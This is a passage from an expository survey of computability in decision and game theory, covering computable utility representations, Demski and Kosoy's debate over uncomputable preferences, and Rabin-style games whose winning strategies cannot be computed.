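- Given any simple gamble, one program can list everything the agent strictly prefers to it, and another can list everything the agent considers strictly worse. The programs list whole regions of gambles, because there are too many gambles to list individually.

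Strict preferences are therefore semidecidable, and the agent doesn't have to recognise ties. The preference over endless rows in the halting example fails the first requirement, because a good number can still appear after any finite run of blanks.

The theorem states that if a computable continuous preference also meets the independence and Archimedean conditions, it has a computable utility function, and the agent prefers whichever gamble has the higher expected utility. Any other computable utility function for the same preference differs from it only in its zero point and unit, which must be computable numbers.

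Suppose that outcomes are amounts of money from 0 to 400 dollars and that x dollars have utility √x/10 for the agent. An observer who doesn't know this formula can calculate the utilities using the two listing programs. The observer sets the utility of 0 dollars at 0 and the utility of 100 dollars at 1, so a gamble that pays 100 dollars with probability q, and nothing otherwise, has utility q.

The observer compares 50 dollars with many of these gambles in parallel. The agent prefers 50 dollars to a 0.70 chance of 100 dollars, but prefers a 0.71 chance to 50 dollars. The utility of 50 dollars is therefore between 0.70 and 0.71, and comparisons with more closely spaced probabilities would narrow this range around the true value of 0.7071….

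For 25 dollars the utility is exactly 0.5, so the comparison with a 0.50 chance never finishes. The comparisons with 0.49 and 0.51 do finish, and they show that the utility is within 0.01 of 0.5. The gambles serve the same purpose as Richter and Wong's reference bundles, but their utilities are known in advance, so the results show how far apart utilities are as well as their order.

For amounts above 100 dollars, the observer makes 100 dollars the certain option and puts the larger amount in the gamble. The agent is indifferent between 100 dollars for certain and a 1/2 chance of 400 dollars, so 400 dollars must have utility 2. The observer again approximates this value from above and below. If an outcome were worse than 0 dollars, the observer would mix it with 100 dollars and compare the mixture with 0 dollars.

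The proof also works if the preference isn't computable but the observer has some other access to the agent's strict preferences. It then shows how to compute utilities from them, however the agent forms those preferences. Lopez-Wild notes that this doesn't guarantee an efficient calculation, which a working economist would need.

### The converse, and what remains open

Lopez-Wild proves that every computable utility function produces a computable continuous preference if the set of outcomes is computably compact. A set is computably compact if, whenever a computable list of open regions covers it, a program can find a finite initial part of the list that already covers it. The amounts from 0 to 400 dollars form such a set, but the real line doesn't. On a computably compact set, a program can calculate the highest and lowest utilities and use them to estimate the expected utility of any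 gamble, which lets it confirm strict preferences.

Lopez-Wild leaves open whether the result holds without compactness, but some restriction is necessary. Suppose that money has no upper limit and each dollar has utility 1. A gamble that pays n² dollars with probability 1/n, and nothing otherwise, has expected utility n. As n grows, the chance of winning shrinks towards zero, so the gamble gets arbitrarily close to paying nothing for certain. But the agent prefers the gamble to a certain dollar for every n above 1, and prefers a certain dollar to nothing. The preference is therefore not continuous, even though the utility function is very simple.

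The proof seems to use compactness only to bound the utility function. If so, the same argument covers any computable utility function with known upper and lower bounds, even one defined on the whole real line.

All of this assumes that the agent knows the probabilities in each gamble. Leonard Savage's theorem derives both probabilities and utilities from an agent's choices, so it also covers events such as elections, where nobody is given the odds. Lopez-Wild asks whether a program can compute both from the agent's choices. Lopez-Wild's later paper, *Computable Qualitative Probability*, gives an algorithm for computing probabilities from an agent's judgments about which of two events is more likely, but this isn't yet a computable version of Savage's theorem.

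## Should an agent be allowed preferences that cannot be computed?

The theorems of Richter and Wong and of Lopez-Wild cover only continuous preferences. That leaves out some preferences that are easy to state, such as wanting something to happen at least once, no matter when. Demski thinks a rational agent may have such preferences, but Vanessa Kosoy, who also works on the theory of rational agents, sees little reason to allow them.

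### Why a computable utility function is continuous

Let an outcome be an endless history, written with one symbol per day from a finite alphabet. A program that computes a history's utility U to within ε must answer after reading finitely many days, say n. It gives the same answer for every history that shares those n days, so their utilities can differ by at most 2ε. Because this holds for every ε > 0, a computable U must be continuous, which means that a long enough beginning of a history fixes its utility to any desired accuracy. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) defines continuity using the tightest upper and lower bounds on utility over all the ways a history could continue after day n. As n grows, both bounds must converge to the history's actual utility.

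For example, if sunshine on day t is worth 2^(−t), the days after the tenth are together worth less than 0.001, so the weather on the first ten days is enough to estimate the utility to within 0.001.

For a given ε, the same deadline works for every history. If there were no such deadline, then for every n there would be a run of n days after which the program is still reading. The alphabet is finite, so infinitely many of these runs start with the same symbol, infinitely many of those have the same second symbol, and so on. These symbols form an endless history on which the program never halts, which contradicts the assumption that it computes U.

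U is therefore bounded, because there are only finitely many beginnings up to the deadline and the program gives one answer for each. This excludes a utility function that grows without limit with the prize in the St. Petersburg game, in which a coin is flipped until it lands tails and the prize doubles with every flip.

A continuous utility function can still be uncomputable. Suppose a 1 on day n is worth 2^(−n) if the nth program in a list of all programs halts, and nothing otherwise. This utility function is continuous because later days add very little utility, but computing it would solve the halting problem.

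### A button and some harder wishes

Demski's example comes from the procrastination paradox. An agent can push a button on any day. Pushing it is worth 10 no matter the day, and never pushing it is worth −10. The agent loses nothing by waiting one more day, but if it always waits, it gets −10.

We can write the history as a row of symbols, 1 for a day with a push and 0 for a day without. After any number of zeros, the history could still be worth 10 or −10. The upper and lower limits therefore stay at 10 and −10 on the endless row of zeros, so U isn't continuous and no program computes it.

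Other wishes about the button are easier or harder to judge. In each row below, the agent gets 10 if the wish comes true and −10 if it doesn't.

| Wish | Guess based on the days so far | Changes to the guess |
|---|---|---|
| A push within 30 days | Exact after 30 days | None after day 30 |
| A push on some day | −10 until a push, then 10 | At most one, upwards |
| No push on any day | 10 until a push, then −10 | At most one, downwards |
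| Exactly one push | −10, then 10 after one push, then −10 after two | At most two |
| Infinitely many pushes | No method converges on every history | No limit |

To prove the last row, suppose some method's guesses converge to the right value on every history. We show the method days without a push until its guess falls below 0, which must happen eventually because a history with no more pushes is worth less than 0. We then show it a push every day until its guess rises above 0, and keep alternating. The resulting history contains infinitely many pushes and is worth 10, but the guess keeps falling below 0, so it never converges to 10. This argument doesn't assume that a program makes the guesses, so unlimited computing power wouldn't help.

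The table also shows which preferences the compromises from the 2020 exchange would allow. If we require only that estimates approach utility from below, an agent is allowed to want a push on some day but not to want no push at all. There is no obvious reason why rationality should distinguish between these two wishes. Limit-computability allows both, as well as the wish for exactly one push, but excludes the wish for infinitely many.

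One commenter objected that Demski had chosen a bad description of the world. If the only outcomes are "pushed" and "not pushed", U is a table with two entries. Demski replied that an agent sees only whether there is a push on a given day, and that two outcomes are too few to represent this. He considered starting the history with an extra symbol that shows whether a push ever comes. That makes U easy to compute, but it allows descriptions that fit no world, such as a first symbol that promises a push followed by endless zeros. He challenged readers to find a description language that makes U computable, covers every world and has no invalid descriptions.

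No such language exists if a program can work out from a description what happens on each day. For every n, take a description of a world whose first push comes on day n. As in the argument about deadlines, infinitely many of these descriptions share their first symbol, infinitely many of those share their second, and so on, which gives a description x that some of them approach. Those descriptions are all worth 10, so x must be worth 10 too, since U is continuous. But they put the first push later and later as they approach x, so x describes a world with no push on any day, which is worth −10, a contradiction.

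### Desirability without worlds

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski argues against a view he calls "reductive utility". On this view, an agent's beliefs are about complete physical configurations of the universe, and its utility is a computable function U of those configurations. He sees the appeal, since an agent that can't evaluate U seems to have no way of using it. But if the agent cares about beauty or consciousness, U has to detect them in an arrangement of particles. The agent also never gets a complete configuration to evaluate. It chooses between propositions such as "I push the button today", which leave almost everything about the universe unspecified.

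Demski's alternative is a theory that Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker developed in the 1960s. In it, acts, states of the world and results are all propositions, which the agent can combine using "and", "or" and "not". As *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* explains, the theory assumes that any proposition the agent considers possible can be divided into more specific ones. No proposition therefore describes a world completely, so a utility function on worlds has nothing to apply to. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) uses the same feature to model agents who develop more detailed values as their understanding grows.

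Every possible proposition X has a probability P(X) and a desirability D(X). If X and Y can't both be true, and at least one of them has positive probability, then

D(X or Y) = [P(X) × D(X) + P(Y) × D(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)].

For example, if X has probability 0.1 and desirability 10, and Y has probability 0.3 and desirability 2, then "X or Y" has desirability (1 + 0.6)/0.4 = 4.

Bolker explains in *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision* how the numbers can also be derived from preferences. His averaging condition is that if X and Y are incompatible and the agent prefers X to Y, then "X or Y" ranks between them. This isn't enough to give probabilities, so he adds a condition called impartiality. Suppose X and Y are incompatible and equally good, and Z is better than both and incompatible with both. If "X or Z" is exactly as good as "Y or Z", this indicates that X and Y are equally probable.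 Impartiality requires every other suitable Z to give the same result. With some continuity assumptions, the two conditions guarantee that probabilities and desirabilities exist.

If there is also a utility function on worlds, D(X) is the probability-weighted average utility of the worlds where X is true. Demski proposes starting from D instead and requiring only that the agent can compute the probabilities and desirabilities of the propositions it considers.

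### Updating on a day without a push

Demski gives the button agent a probability of 2^(−(t+1)) that the push comes on day t, so 1/4 for day 1, 1/8 for day 2, and so on. These add up to 1/2, which leaves a probability of 1/2 that the button is never pushed. At the start, the agent's expected utility is 1/2 × 10 + 1/2 × (−10) = 0.

Suppose day 1 passes without a push. A later push had probability 1/4 and no push at all had probability 1/2, so the averaging rule gives

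D(no push on day 1) = [1/4 × 10 + 1/2 × (−10)] / (3/4) = −3.33….

This is consistent with the initial value. A push on day 1 had probability 1/4 and desirability 10, and no push on day 1 had probability 3/4 and desirability −10/3, so the expected desirability was 0. After n days without a push, the probability of a later push is 1/(1 + 2^n).

| Days without a push | Probability of a later push | Desirability |
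|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −3.33 |
| 2 | 1/5 | −6 |
| 10 | 1/1,025 | −9.98 |

Demski points out that the agent pushes at once, because a push today is always worth 10. The agent can calculate every number in the table, although no program can compute U from the history.

This works because late pushes are improbable. If we check the first ten days and value the history at −10 unless we have seen a push, the probability that we are wrong is 1/2,048. We can make this probability as small as we like by checking more days.

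Demski suggested in the comments that computable desirabilities need not come from a computable utility function, although he hadn't proved it. The button is an example, but the obstacle is more general. Bolker notes that the utility function U is a Radon–Nikodym derivative, which here means the limit of desirability as propositions become more specific. Hoyrup, Rojas and Weihrauch proved in *Computability of the Radon-Nikodym derivative* (2011) that no program can calculate this derivative in general, even with full access to the two measures that define it. Starting from computable desirabilities therefore allows an agent more preferences than starting from a computable utility function.

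### Kosoy's random machine

In her review of Demski's post, Kosoy asks how often U is uncomputable while all the expectations the agent needs are computable. She keeps Demski's button but changes the probabilities. At the beginning of time, fair coin flips generate a random program, and the button is pushed on day n if the program halts after n steps.

The probability of any particular beginning of the history is still computable. A machine can read at most n coin flips in n steps, so we can try all 2^n sequences and count how many lead to a push by day n. But the probability that a push ever comes is the probability that a random program halts, known as Chaitin's constant, Ω. The agent's expected utility is therefore 10Ω − 10(1 − Ω) = 20Ω − 10.

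No program can compute Ω, because such a program would let us solve the halting problem. We could run all programs in parallel and add up the probabilities of those that halt. A program of k bits has probability 2^(−k). If we could compute Ω, we would know when the sum was less than 2^(−k) below it. Any k-bit program still running at that point will never halt, since halting would take the sum above Ω.

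The agent could still make a single decision, such as whether to accept 3 units of utility instead of the machine's result, because its program could store the right answer. But no program can estimate the machine's desirability to any requested accuracy. We also can't calculate, for every ε, a deadline after which a push has a probability of less than ε, because we could then estimate Ω to within ε by counting pushes up to that deadline.

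Demski's defence is that the agent need not obey countable additivity, the rule that the probability of a push on some day is the sum of the probabilities for the separate days. He argues that an agent can't enforce a rule about infinitely many beliefs, because it can check only finitely many. Without this rule, the agent can choose a computable probability c for "no push ever", provided c is at most the true value, 1 − Ω. For example, c could be the probability of one program that obviously loops. The agent can then calculate every update, and its beliefs about any finite set of propositions are consistent.

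But the agent no longer learns properly. Suppose c is 0.1 and 1 − Ω is 0.4. As days pass without a push, the agent's probability that none will ever come rises from 0.1 towards 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, and never goes higher. The desirability of its prospects falls only from 8 towards 5, even if the history is an endless row of zeros, which is worth −10. If the agent's probabilities were countably additive, a theorem of Paul Lévy would guarantee that its expected utility converges to the true utility with probability 1.

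This agent also violates one of the continuity assumptions in Bolker's theorem. As n grows, "no push in the first n days" narrows to "no push ever", so its desirability should approach −10. Demski accepts a similar result for agents that use logical induction. If delay has a real benefit, such an agent may always believe that it will push the button later, and never push it. He considers this belief coherent but grants that people might object strongly to a system that behaved this way.

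### When there is no best policy

Kosoy also objects that if U is discontinuous, there may be no optimal policy. Suppose a push on day n is worth 1 − 2^(−n) and never pushing is worth 0. Day 1 is worth 1/2, day 2 is worth 3/4, and so on. Whichever day the agent chooses, the next would be better, but if it never pushes, it gets the worst outcome. Choosing the day at random doesn't help, because the agent could always do better by adding one to the day it draws.

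Wyeth and Hutter give a similar example, which also has no best time to act. The agent receives a reward of 1 − 1/t if it first takes a certain action at step t, and nothing at any other step. This reward rises more slowly, so the agent must wait until step 1,000 to get 0.999. With the button to which Kosoy's objection was applied, where the reward is 1 − 2^(−n), it needs to wait only ten days.

Wyeth and Hutter prove that an optimal policy exists if U is continuous and there are finitely many possible actions and observations at each step. The proof takes a sequence of policies whose values approach the best achievable value, and selects from it policies that agree with one another for longer and longer. These converge to a single policy, and continuity ensures that its value is the limit of theirs. In the button example, the policies "push on day 1", "push on day 2" and so on converge to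 "never push". Their values approach 1, but never pushing is worth 0. If we changed that 0 to 1, U would be continuous and never pushing would be optimal.

A discontinuous U can still have an optimal policy. In Demski's original example, pushing on any day is optimal. If no optimal policy exists, the agent can still get as close as it likes to the best achievable value, for instance by deciding in advance to push on day 10. Demski makes a similar point in his reply to Kosoy. He would aim for a limit on the agent's losses instead of an optimal policy, though he expects this to be harder for utilities than for beliefs.

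Learning such a policy can be much harder. Suppose the agent wants a push to succeed eventually and has two buttons, one that never works and one that works once in a billion pushes on average. If it keeps pushing the second button forever, it will succeed with probability 1. But a million trials of each button would almost certainly show no difference between them, and because the working button could be even less reliable, no fixed number of trials is enough for every case.

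*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) proves that this problem doesn't arise for uniformly continuous objectives, where one deadline works for all histories. An agent can then learn a nearly optimal policy with high probability. Yang, Littman and Carbin proved in 2022 that there is no such guarantee for objectives in linear temporal logic, a formal language that can express wishes like "a push on some day".

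### Why allow these preferences at all?

Discontinuous preferences are inconvenient for these reasons, but an agent might have them anyway. One commenter on Demski's post argued that we shouldn't change what we want just because something else would be easier to optimise. Someone might prefer a universe where no pattern that destroys all life ever arises, even if no program could determine whether one will. Another commenter replied that an agent's utility function comes from its own judgments, and that a computational agent can't make uncomputable judgments. Richter and Wong take a similar view of economic preferences.

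The reply doesn't settle the matter, because an agent can make computable judgments that don't correspond to any computable function of whole histories. The first button agent, for example, can compute how good its prospects are at every stage, and these judgments are consistent with wanting the button to be pushed on at least one day.

Demski wants a theory that covers as many coherent preferences as possible, so that it doesn't exclude any that people have. He admits he hasn't shown that this breadth helps with learning. Kosoy would rather understand computable utility functions thoroughly before generalising. She agrees with Demski that agents should be able to value people or paperclips without first describing them in terms of particles, but she thinks this is compatible with having a utility function. Her proposal, infra-Bayesian physicalism, keeps utility functions and changes how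 the agent calculates expectations. She also thinks the Jeffrey–Bolker theory is incomplete without an account of the language in which the agent expresses propositions and of how it learns their desirabilities.

Demski later wrote that he had combined three separate points into a "false dichotomy". The first is that beliefs can apply directly to events, without any need for complete worlds. The second is that utilities can too. The third is that, if utilities apply directly to events, it becomes more natural to suppose that the underlying function on worlds is uncomputable. Someone could accept the first two and still require all of an agent's preferences to be computable. Kosoy's random machine is a problem only for the third, since it shows that moving from worlds to events doesn't by itself make the agent's expectations computable.

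## Can a game have a checkable winner and no computable winning strategy?

In the examples so far, no program could compute some function the agent needed, whether eval, U or an expected utility. Michael Rabin described a different case in *Effective computability of winning strategies* (1957). A program can record the moves of his game and work out who has won. One of the players can always win, but no program can compute a winning strategy for that player.

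### Rabin's game

Two players choose whole numbers from 0 upwards, with no upper limit. They both know a computable function g.

1. Player I chooses i.
2. Player II sees i and chooses j.
3. Player I sees j and chooses k.

Player I wins if g(k) = i + j, and player II wins otherwise. The outcome is the record (i, j, k), so eval only has to copy the moves. A program can find the winner by computing g(k) and comparing it with i + j.

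Suppose first that g(k) = 2k, so the values of g are the even numbers. Player II wins by making the sum odd, replying 1 to an even i and 0 to an odd i. If player I opens with 7, player II replies 0, the sum is 7, and no k gives 2k = 7. Player II's rule is a winning strategy, meaning a rule that gives a move for every situation and wins whatever the opponent does.

For other functions g, let G be the set of values g takes. A program can list G by calculating g(0), g(1), g(2) and so on, so if i + j is in G, player I will eventually find a winning k by searching. Player II needs a reply that puts i + j outside G, so that the sum never appears on the list.

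One of the players has a winning strategy whatever g is. If there is an i for which every sum i + j is in G, player I wins by opening with that i. Otherwise, player II can answer any i with a j for which i + j is not in G. Suppes (1958), in a review of Rabin's paper, says the theorem is surprising because classical results of Zermelo and von Neumann guarantee that a winning strategy exists.

### Simple sets

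Rabin's theorem is about the case where G is a simple set. A set of whole numbers is simple if it meets three conditions:

- A program can list it.
- Infinitely many numbers are outside it.
- No program can list an infinite set of numbers that are all outside it.

The even numbers meet the first two conditions but not the third, because a program can list the odd numbers.

Emil Post proved in 1944 that simple sets exist. To build a simple set G, we number all the programs that list whole numbers, starting with program 0, and run them in parallel. The first time program e lists a number greater than 2e, we put that number into G and ignore everything else program e lists.

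This procedure lists G, so G meets the first condition. It meets the third because any program e that lists infinitely many numbers eventually lists one greater than 2e, and that number is in G. It meets the second because programs n, n + 1, n + 2 and so on contribute only numbers above 2n, so at most n of the 2n + 1 numbers from 0 to 2n are in G. This leaves infinitely many numbers outside G.

### Why no program can win

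Let g list the members of a simple set G. Player II has a winning strategy, because infinitely many numbers are outside G and so some t ≥ i is outside G. Player II replies t − i, which makes the sum t. Because t is outside G, no k gives g(k) = t.

Suppose a program computes a winning reply w(i) for every i. Then i + w(i) is always outside G. We could run the program on 0, 1, 2 and so on, and list the sums. The list would contain infinitely many different numbers, because i + w(i) is never smaller than i. But G is simple, so no program can list an infinite set of numbers outside it. Therefore no program computes a winning reply for every i.

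The winning strategy is still limit-computable. Player II can start with j = 0 and calculate the values of g one by one. Whenever the current sum turns up among them, player II raises j until the sum is a number that hasn't. This happens only finitely many times, and the last j wins. But player II has to move at some point, and the calculation doesn't reveal whether j has reached its final value.

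The proof depends on player I having infinitely many first moves. If player I has to choose i from 0 to 999, the sums i + w(i) form a finite set, and a program can list any finite set of numbers outside G. A table of 1,000 correct replies is then a computable winning strategy. But there is no general method for filling in the table, because we can confirm that a sum is in G but not that it is outside.

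If player I must instead choose k from 0 to 999, player II can calculate the 1,000 possible values of g and make the sum larger than all of them.

In Rabin's game, we know which player can win. *Undecidable Problems* (Poonen, 2012) shows that no program can determine which player can win for every game in which the winner of a finished play is computable, even if the games have only one move. For any program p, there is a game in which a player names a number and wins if p halts within that many steps. The player can win this game exactly when p halts.

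### Playing the same program repeatedly

According to Suppes, Rabin also proved that if the players repeat the game and player II always uses the same computable strategy, player I can discover how to beat it after finitely many plays.

Player I can find a winning pair (i, k) without knowing player II's program by trying pairs in an order that eventually reaches every one, opening with i and finishing with k. Player II's sums form an infinite set that a program can list, so at least one of them is in G and some pair must win. Player I can then repeat that pair and win every time.

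No fixed number of plays is enough against every opponent, because player II's program could store correct replies to the first million values of i. The method also fails if player II's replies change from one play to the next.

### Polynomials and busy beavers

A game with a checkable winner can lack a computable winning strategy even when its rules are ordinary arithmetic and don't rely on a set designed to defeat every program, as Post's was. Jones (1991), in *Computational complexity of winning strategies in two player polynomial games*, considers games in which two players take turns choosing values for the variables of a polynomial with integer coefficients. The player who moves last wins if the polynomial equals 0. The even-number version of Rabin's game is one of these games, with the polynomial X₁ + X₂ − 2X₃.

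| Number of variables | What Jones proved |
|---|---|
| 6 | There may be no computable winning strategy for either player |
| 4 | There may be no winning strategy that runs in polynomial time |
| 2 | Deciding whether the first player can win is NP-complete |

A strategy runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. NP-complete problems are the hardest problems whose "yes" answers are quick to check, and nobody knows a fast method for solving any of them.

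Poonen explains that Jones got his uncomputable games from Hilbert's tenth problem, which is to find a method for deciding whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. The proof that no such method exists shows that polynomial equations can describe any set that a program can list, including a simple set. A number belongs to the set exactly when the equation for that number has a solution. Player I can therefore show that i + j is in G by choosing values for the other variables, instead of naming k.

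Velupillai's *Computability and Complexity in Games* introduces the busy beaver through another of Jones's variations on Rabin's game. A similar game can be defined without a simple set. Player I chooses a number of states n, and player II chooses a number of steps t. Player I then names an n-state Turing machine and a step number greater than t, and wins if the machine, started on a blank tape, halts at exactly that step.

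Player II wins by choosing any number at least as large as S(n), the length of the longest finite run of any n-state machine. But S(n) eventually exceeds every computable function, so any program that plays as player II can be beaten for all but finitely many values of n.

Random guessing doesn't help either, because for large n the winning answers lie beyond any range that a program can calculate. But it works fairly well in Rabin's game with Post's set, because at least half of the numbers from 0 to 2n are outside G. If player II picks the sum at random from a long enough range, the chance of winning is close to 1/2 or better.

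### How hard can winning be?

A solution to the halting problem would be enough to win Rabin's game, because player II could then check whether a sum ever appears on the list. A longer game can require more than that, for example if player I names a program and player II has to say whether it prints infinitely many digits.

- If player II answers "yes", player I names a number m, and player II must name a step by which the program has printed m digits.
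- If player II answers "no", player II must also name a number m that the program will never reach. Player I wins by naming a step by which it has printed m digits.

We can check who won by running the program for the stated number of steps. Player II can win by answering correctly, but a wrong answer lets Player I force a win. Every winning strategy for Player II therefore solves Turing's problem of determining whether a program prints forever, which is strictly harder than the halting problem.

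Blass (1972), in *Complexity of Winning Strategies*, worked out how hard it can be to compute a winning strategy for such games. His games needn't have a fixed length, but in every play a program can name the winner after finitely many moves. He measured the difficulty of winning by the hyperarithmetical hierarchy, which sorts uncomputable functions into levels above the computable ones. The first level up contains the functions that a program could compute if it had the answers to the halting problem. Programs with those answers have a halting problem of their own, whose solution gives the next level, and so on. The hierarchy continues past all the finite levels, for as long as a program can describe the order of the levels.

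Blass proved that one of the players always has a winning strategy somewhere in this hierarchy. He labels each position with the player who can win from there. If a player has already won, the label is that player. Otherwise, the label is the player to move if some move leads to a position with that player's label, and the opponent if none does.

Only one labelling follows these rules. If two labellings disagreed about a position, they would also disagree about some position one move later, then about some position a move after that, and so on. This would give an endless play that nobody wins, which the game doesn't allow. By a standard theorem, a function that is the only one to satisfy rules as simple as these must be in the hierarchy. The player who can win from the start wins by always moving to a position with their own label.

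He also proved that this limit cannot be lowered. For any set A in the hierarchy, he describes a game with computable rules in which player I names a number n and player II says whether n is in A. Each player must then try to write an infinite sequence with certain properties, which a program can check term by term. If player II's answer is right, such a sequence exists only for player II, and if it is wrong, one exists only for player I. The first player to write a term that fails the check loses. Any winning strategy for player II must therefore answer every question about A correctly.

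If a game has a fixed number of moves, the finite levels of the hierarchy contain a winning strategy, so the hardest of these games have no fixed length. If a program can confirm one player's wins but not the other's, there may be no winning strategy even in the full hierarchy. Blass gives a game of this kind in which player II wins only by correctly continuing a sequence forever. Player II has a winning strategy in this game, but none of player II's winning strategies is in the hierarchy.

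### Backward induction

When a game has payoffs instead of just a winner, we usually solve it by backward induction. We find the best last move in every situation, and then the best earlier moves given what will follow.

*Computational Playability of Backward Induction Solutions* (Tashiro, 1997) gives a two-move game in which no program can always choose player 2's best move. Player 1 names a number x. Player 2 sees x and names a number y. If y encodes a complete record of program x halting when run on its own code, player 2 pays nothing. Otherwise player 2 pays 1. A program can calculate the payment by checking the record line by line.

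Player 2 always has a best reply, but no program can compute it for every x, because such a program would solve the halting problem. If its reply to x is a valid record, program x halts on its own code. If the reply isn't a valid record, none exists, because naming one would have been a better reply, so program x doesn't halt on its own code.

Tashiro also shows that the difficulty disappears if player 2's payment is a polynomial in x and y with integer coefficients. Once player 2 knows x, only y can vary, and a program can calculate a bound beyond which the highest power of y makes the payment larger than necessary. Player 2 can then find the best reply by trying every y up to that bound. Jones's games with six variables show that polynomial rules don't remove the difficulty when more choices remain.

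Tashiro (1997), in *Computational Playability of Backward-Induction Solutions and Nash Equilibria*, changes the payments. Player 2 pays x if y is a valid record for program x, and x + y + 1 if it isn't. Player 1 pays y if x is a valid record for program y, and x + y + 1 if it isn't. Player 2's best replies are still uncomputable, but a program can decide whether any given pair (x, y) is a Nash equilibrium, a pair where neither player could pay less by changing only their own number.

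A player whose number is above 0 and isn't a valid record would pay less by switching to 0. Program 0 never halts in Tashiro's numbering, so (0, 0) is an equilibrium. In any other equilibrium, both numbers are above 0 and each is a valid record for the other, which a program can check.

Tashiro concludes that players can play the Nash equilibria but not the backward-induction solution. These are rather different tasks, because an equilibrium here is a pair of numbers that we can check without knowing how player 2 would reply to any other x, while a backward-induction strategy has to include all those replies.

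### Best responses in repeated games

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Nachbar and Zame (1996), in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, study games like this repeated forever, with each round worth a fixed fraction of the one before. They prove that a computable strategy can have a best response but no computable best response.

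Dargaj and Simonsen (2020), in *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies*, show how to build such an opponent when players care about their long-run average payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, their method gives an opponent that cooperates as long as we do, but that also tests us in rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The test in round 2ⁿ is about program n, run with its own number n as input:

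- If the program halts and prints 0, we must cooperate in that round.
- If it halts and prints anything else, we must defect.
- If it never halts, we may do either.

The opponent runs the programs during the game, without knowing the answers in advance. If a program halts and shows that we failed an earlier test, the opponent defects forever.

A player who passes every test averages 3, because the tests become so rare that they don't affect the average. This is the best anyone can do, since a player who sets off the punishment averages at most 1. But no program can pass every test. Suppose a program P did. Then we could write a program q that takes a number n, simulates P's match against this opponent up to round 2^n, and prints 1 if P cooperates in that round and 0 if P defects. When q is run on its own number, P passes the test in round 2^q only if it defects when q prints 1 and cooperates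 when q prints 0. But q prints 1 if P cooperates and 0 if P defects, so P fails that test. Every program therefore averages at most 1.

Knoblauch proved in 1994 that the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma has a computable strategy that has a best response but no computable one. Dargaj and Simonsen showed that, when players care about their average payoff, a game has this property exactly when the player's highest possible payoff is above their minmax payoff. The minmax payoff is the lowest payoff an opponent can hold the player to if the player always makes the best reply. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the highest payoff is 5 and the minmax payoff is 1. In rock-paper-scissors the two are equal, because every action has a reply that beats it. A player facing any program can run it to see what it will play and choose the winning reply.

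The long-run average isn't a computable utility function, because we can learn nothing about it from any finite number of rounds. With discounting, a program can estimate the value of any play, so Nachbar and Zame's result is the better example of a case where only finding the best response is hard. But discounting also makes that difficulty much less serious. If each round is worth 0.9 times the one before, all the rounds after round 81 are together worth less than 0.01. We could simulate the opponent's program against all 2⁸¹ sequences of our own moves, choose the best, and be within 0.01 of the best possible total. So for any ε > 0, some computable response is within ε of optimal, even if none is exactly optimal.

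Nachbar and Zame wanted a consistent model of players with limited reasoning. Economists had mostly used finite automata, machines with a fixed amount of memory. If an automaton can play a strategy, some automaton can play a best response to it, but there may be no automaton that can find that response. A Turing machine can always find it, so Nachbar and Zame asked whether a theory in which all players are Turing machines would avoid the problem, and their theorem shows that it wouldn't. But stricter limits on the players can help. *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* (2013) shows how to find equilibria of repeated games efficiently when the players have bounded computing power, under standard assumptions from cryptography.

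### What carries over to real players

Rabin wrote, in a passage that Tashiro quotes, that a player who can always win in theory "cannot do so in practice". That claim is too strong for real players, because nobody can name numbers of unlimited size. If all three numbers in Rabin's game must be below 1,000, there are a billion possible plays, and a computer can check them all. The same method solves every game of perfect information with a limited number of moves and a finite number of options at each move, although a game like Go has too many possible plays to check in practice.

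But solving smaller versions doesn't solve the original game. A reply that wins when k must be below 1,000 may lose when player I can go up to a million. For each i, player II's smallest winning reply stops changing once the limit on k is high enough, but no program can calculate a high enough limit for every i, because player II could use that program to compute a winning strategy.

Chess on an infinite board with finitely many pieces has infinitely many possible positions. Even so, Poonen reports that Brumleve, Hamkins and Schlicht proved that a program can decide whether White can force mate within a given number of moves. When Poonen wrote, nobody knew whether a program could decide if White can force mate with no limit on the number of moves.

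Poonen also cites Robert Hearn's proof that games between teams can be undecidable even with only finitely many positions, if the players can't see everything that happens. In such games, a good move depends on what each teammate has seen so far, and when play can go on indefinitely, there is no limit to how many different histories they may have seen.

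## Can the best action be uncomputable when the world's rules are known?

In Rabin's game, no program could compute the winning replies because player II needed a reply to each of infinitely many openings. An agent with no opponent may have only one choice to make. If it chooses a whole number, or anything else that a program can print in full, some program stores the best choice and prints it. A single best action can be uncomputable only if it contains an infinite amount of information, as a real number can.

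### A dial with no computable best setting

Suppose an agent can set a dial anywhere from 0 to 1, and the setting x has the value f(x). The agent knows the rules of its world, so a program can estimate f(x) to any accuracy from a good enough approximation to x. Such a function is continuous, so it reaches a maximum on this interval, but it may do so only at uncomputable numbers, whose digits no program can print one after another. Andrzej Grzegorczyk asked in the 1950s whether this could happen. *Computability and Analysis, a Historical Approach* (Brattka, 2016) recounts that Daniel Lacombe announced in 1957 that it can, and that Lacombe and Ernst Specker later published independent proofs. Specker's *Der Satz vom Maximum in der Rekursiven Analysis* appeared in 1959.

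Specker used a Kleene tree, an infinite tree that a program can draw to any height, although no program can follow an infinite path through it. The same idea works with decimal digits. Suppose all programs are numbered and each program n is run on the number n. A setting x is safe if its decimal digits are all 3s and 7s and, for every n, its nth digit differs from whatever program n prints.

- Safe settings exist. We get one by writing 7 in the nth place if program n prints 3, and 3 otherwise.
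- No safe setting is computable. If program q printed the nth decimal of x for every n, then on its own number it would print the qth decimal of x, so x wouldn't be safe.
- A program can list open intervals that cover all the unsafe settings and no safe ones. It lists the gaps where every number has some decimal other than 3 or 7, such as the gap from −1 to 0.333…. Whenever it finds that program n prints 3, it adds the intervals of numbers whose nth decimal is 3, and it does the same for 7.

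To define f(x), we start with 1. For each k where the kth interval on the list contains x, we subtract 2^(−k) times the distance from x to the nearer end of that interval. The first k intervals determine f(x) to within 2^(−k), so f is computable. Its maximum is 1, which it reaches only at the safe settings, none of which is computable.

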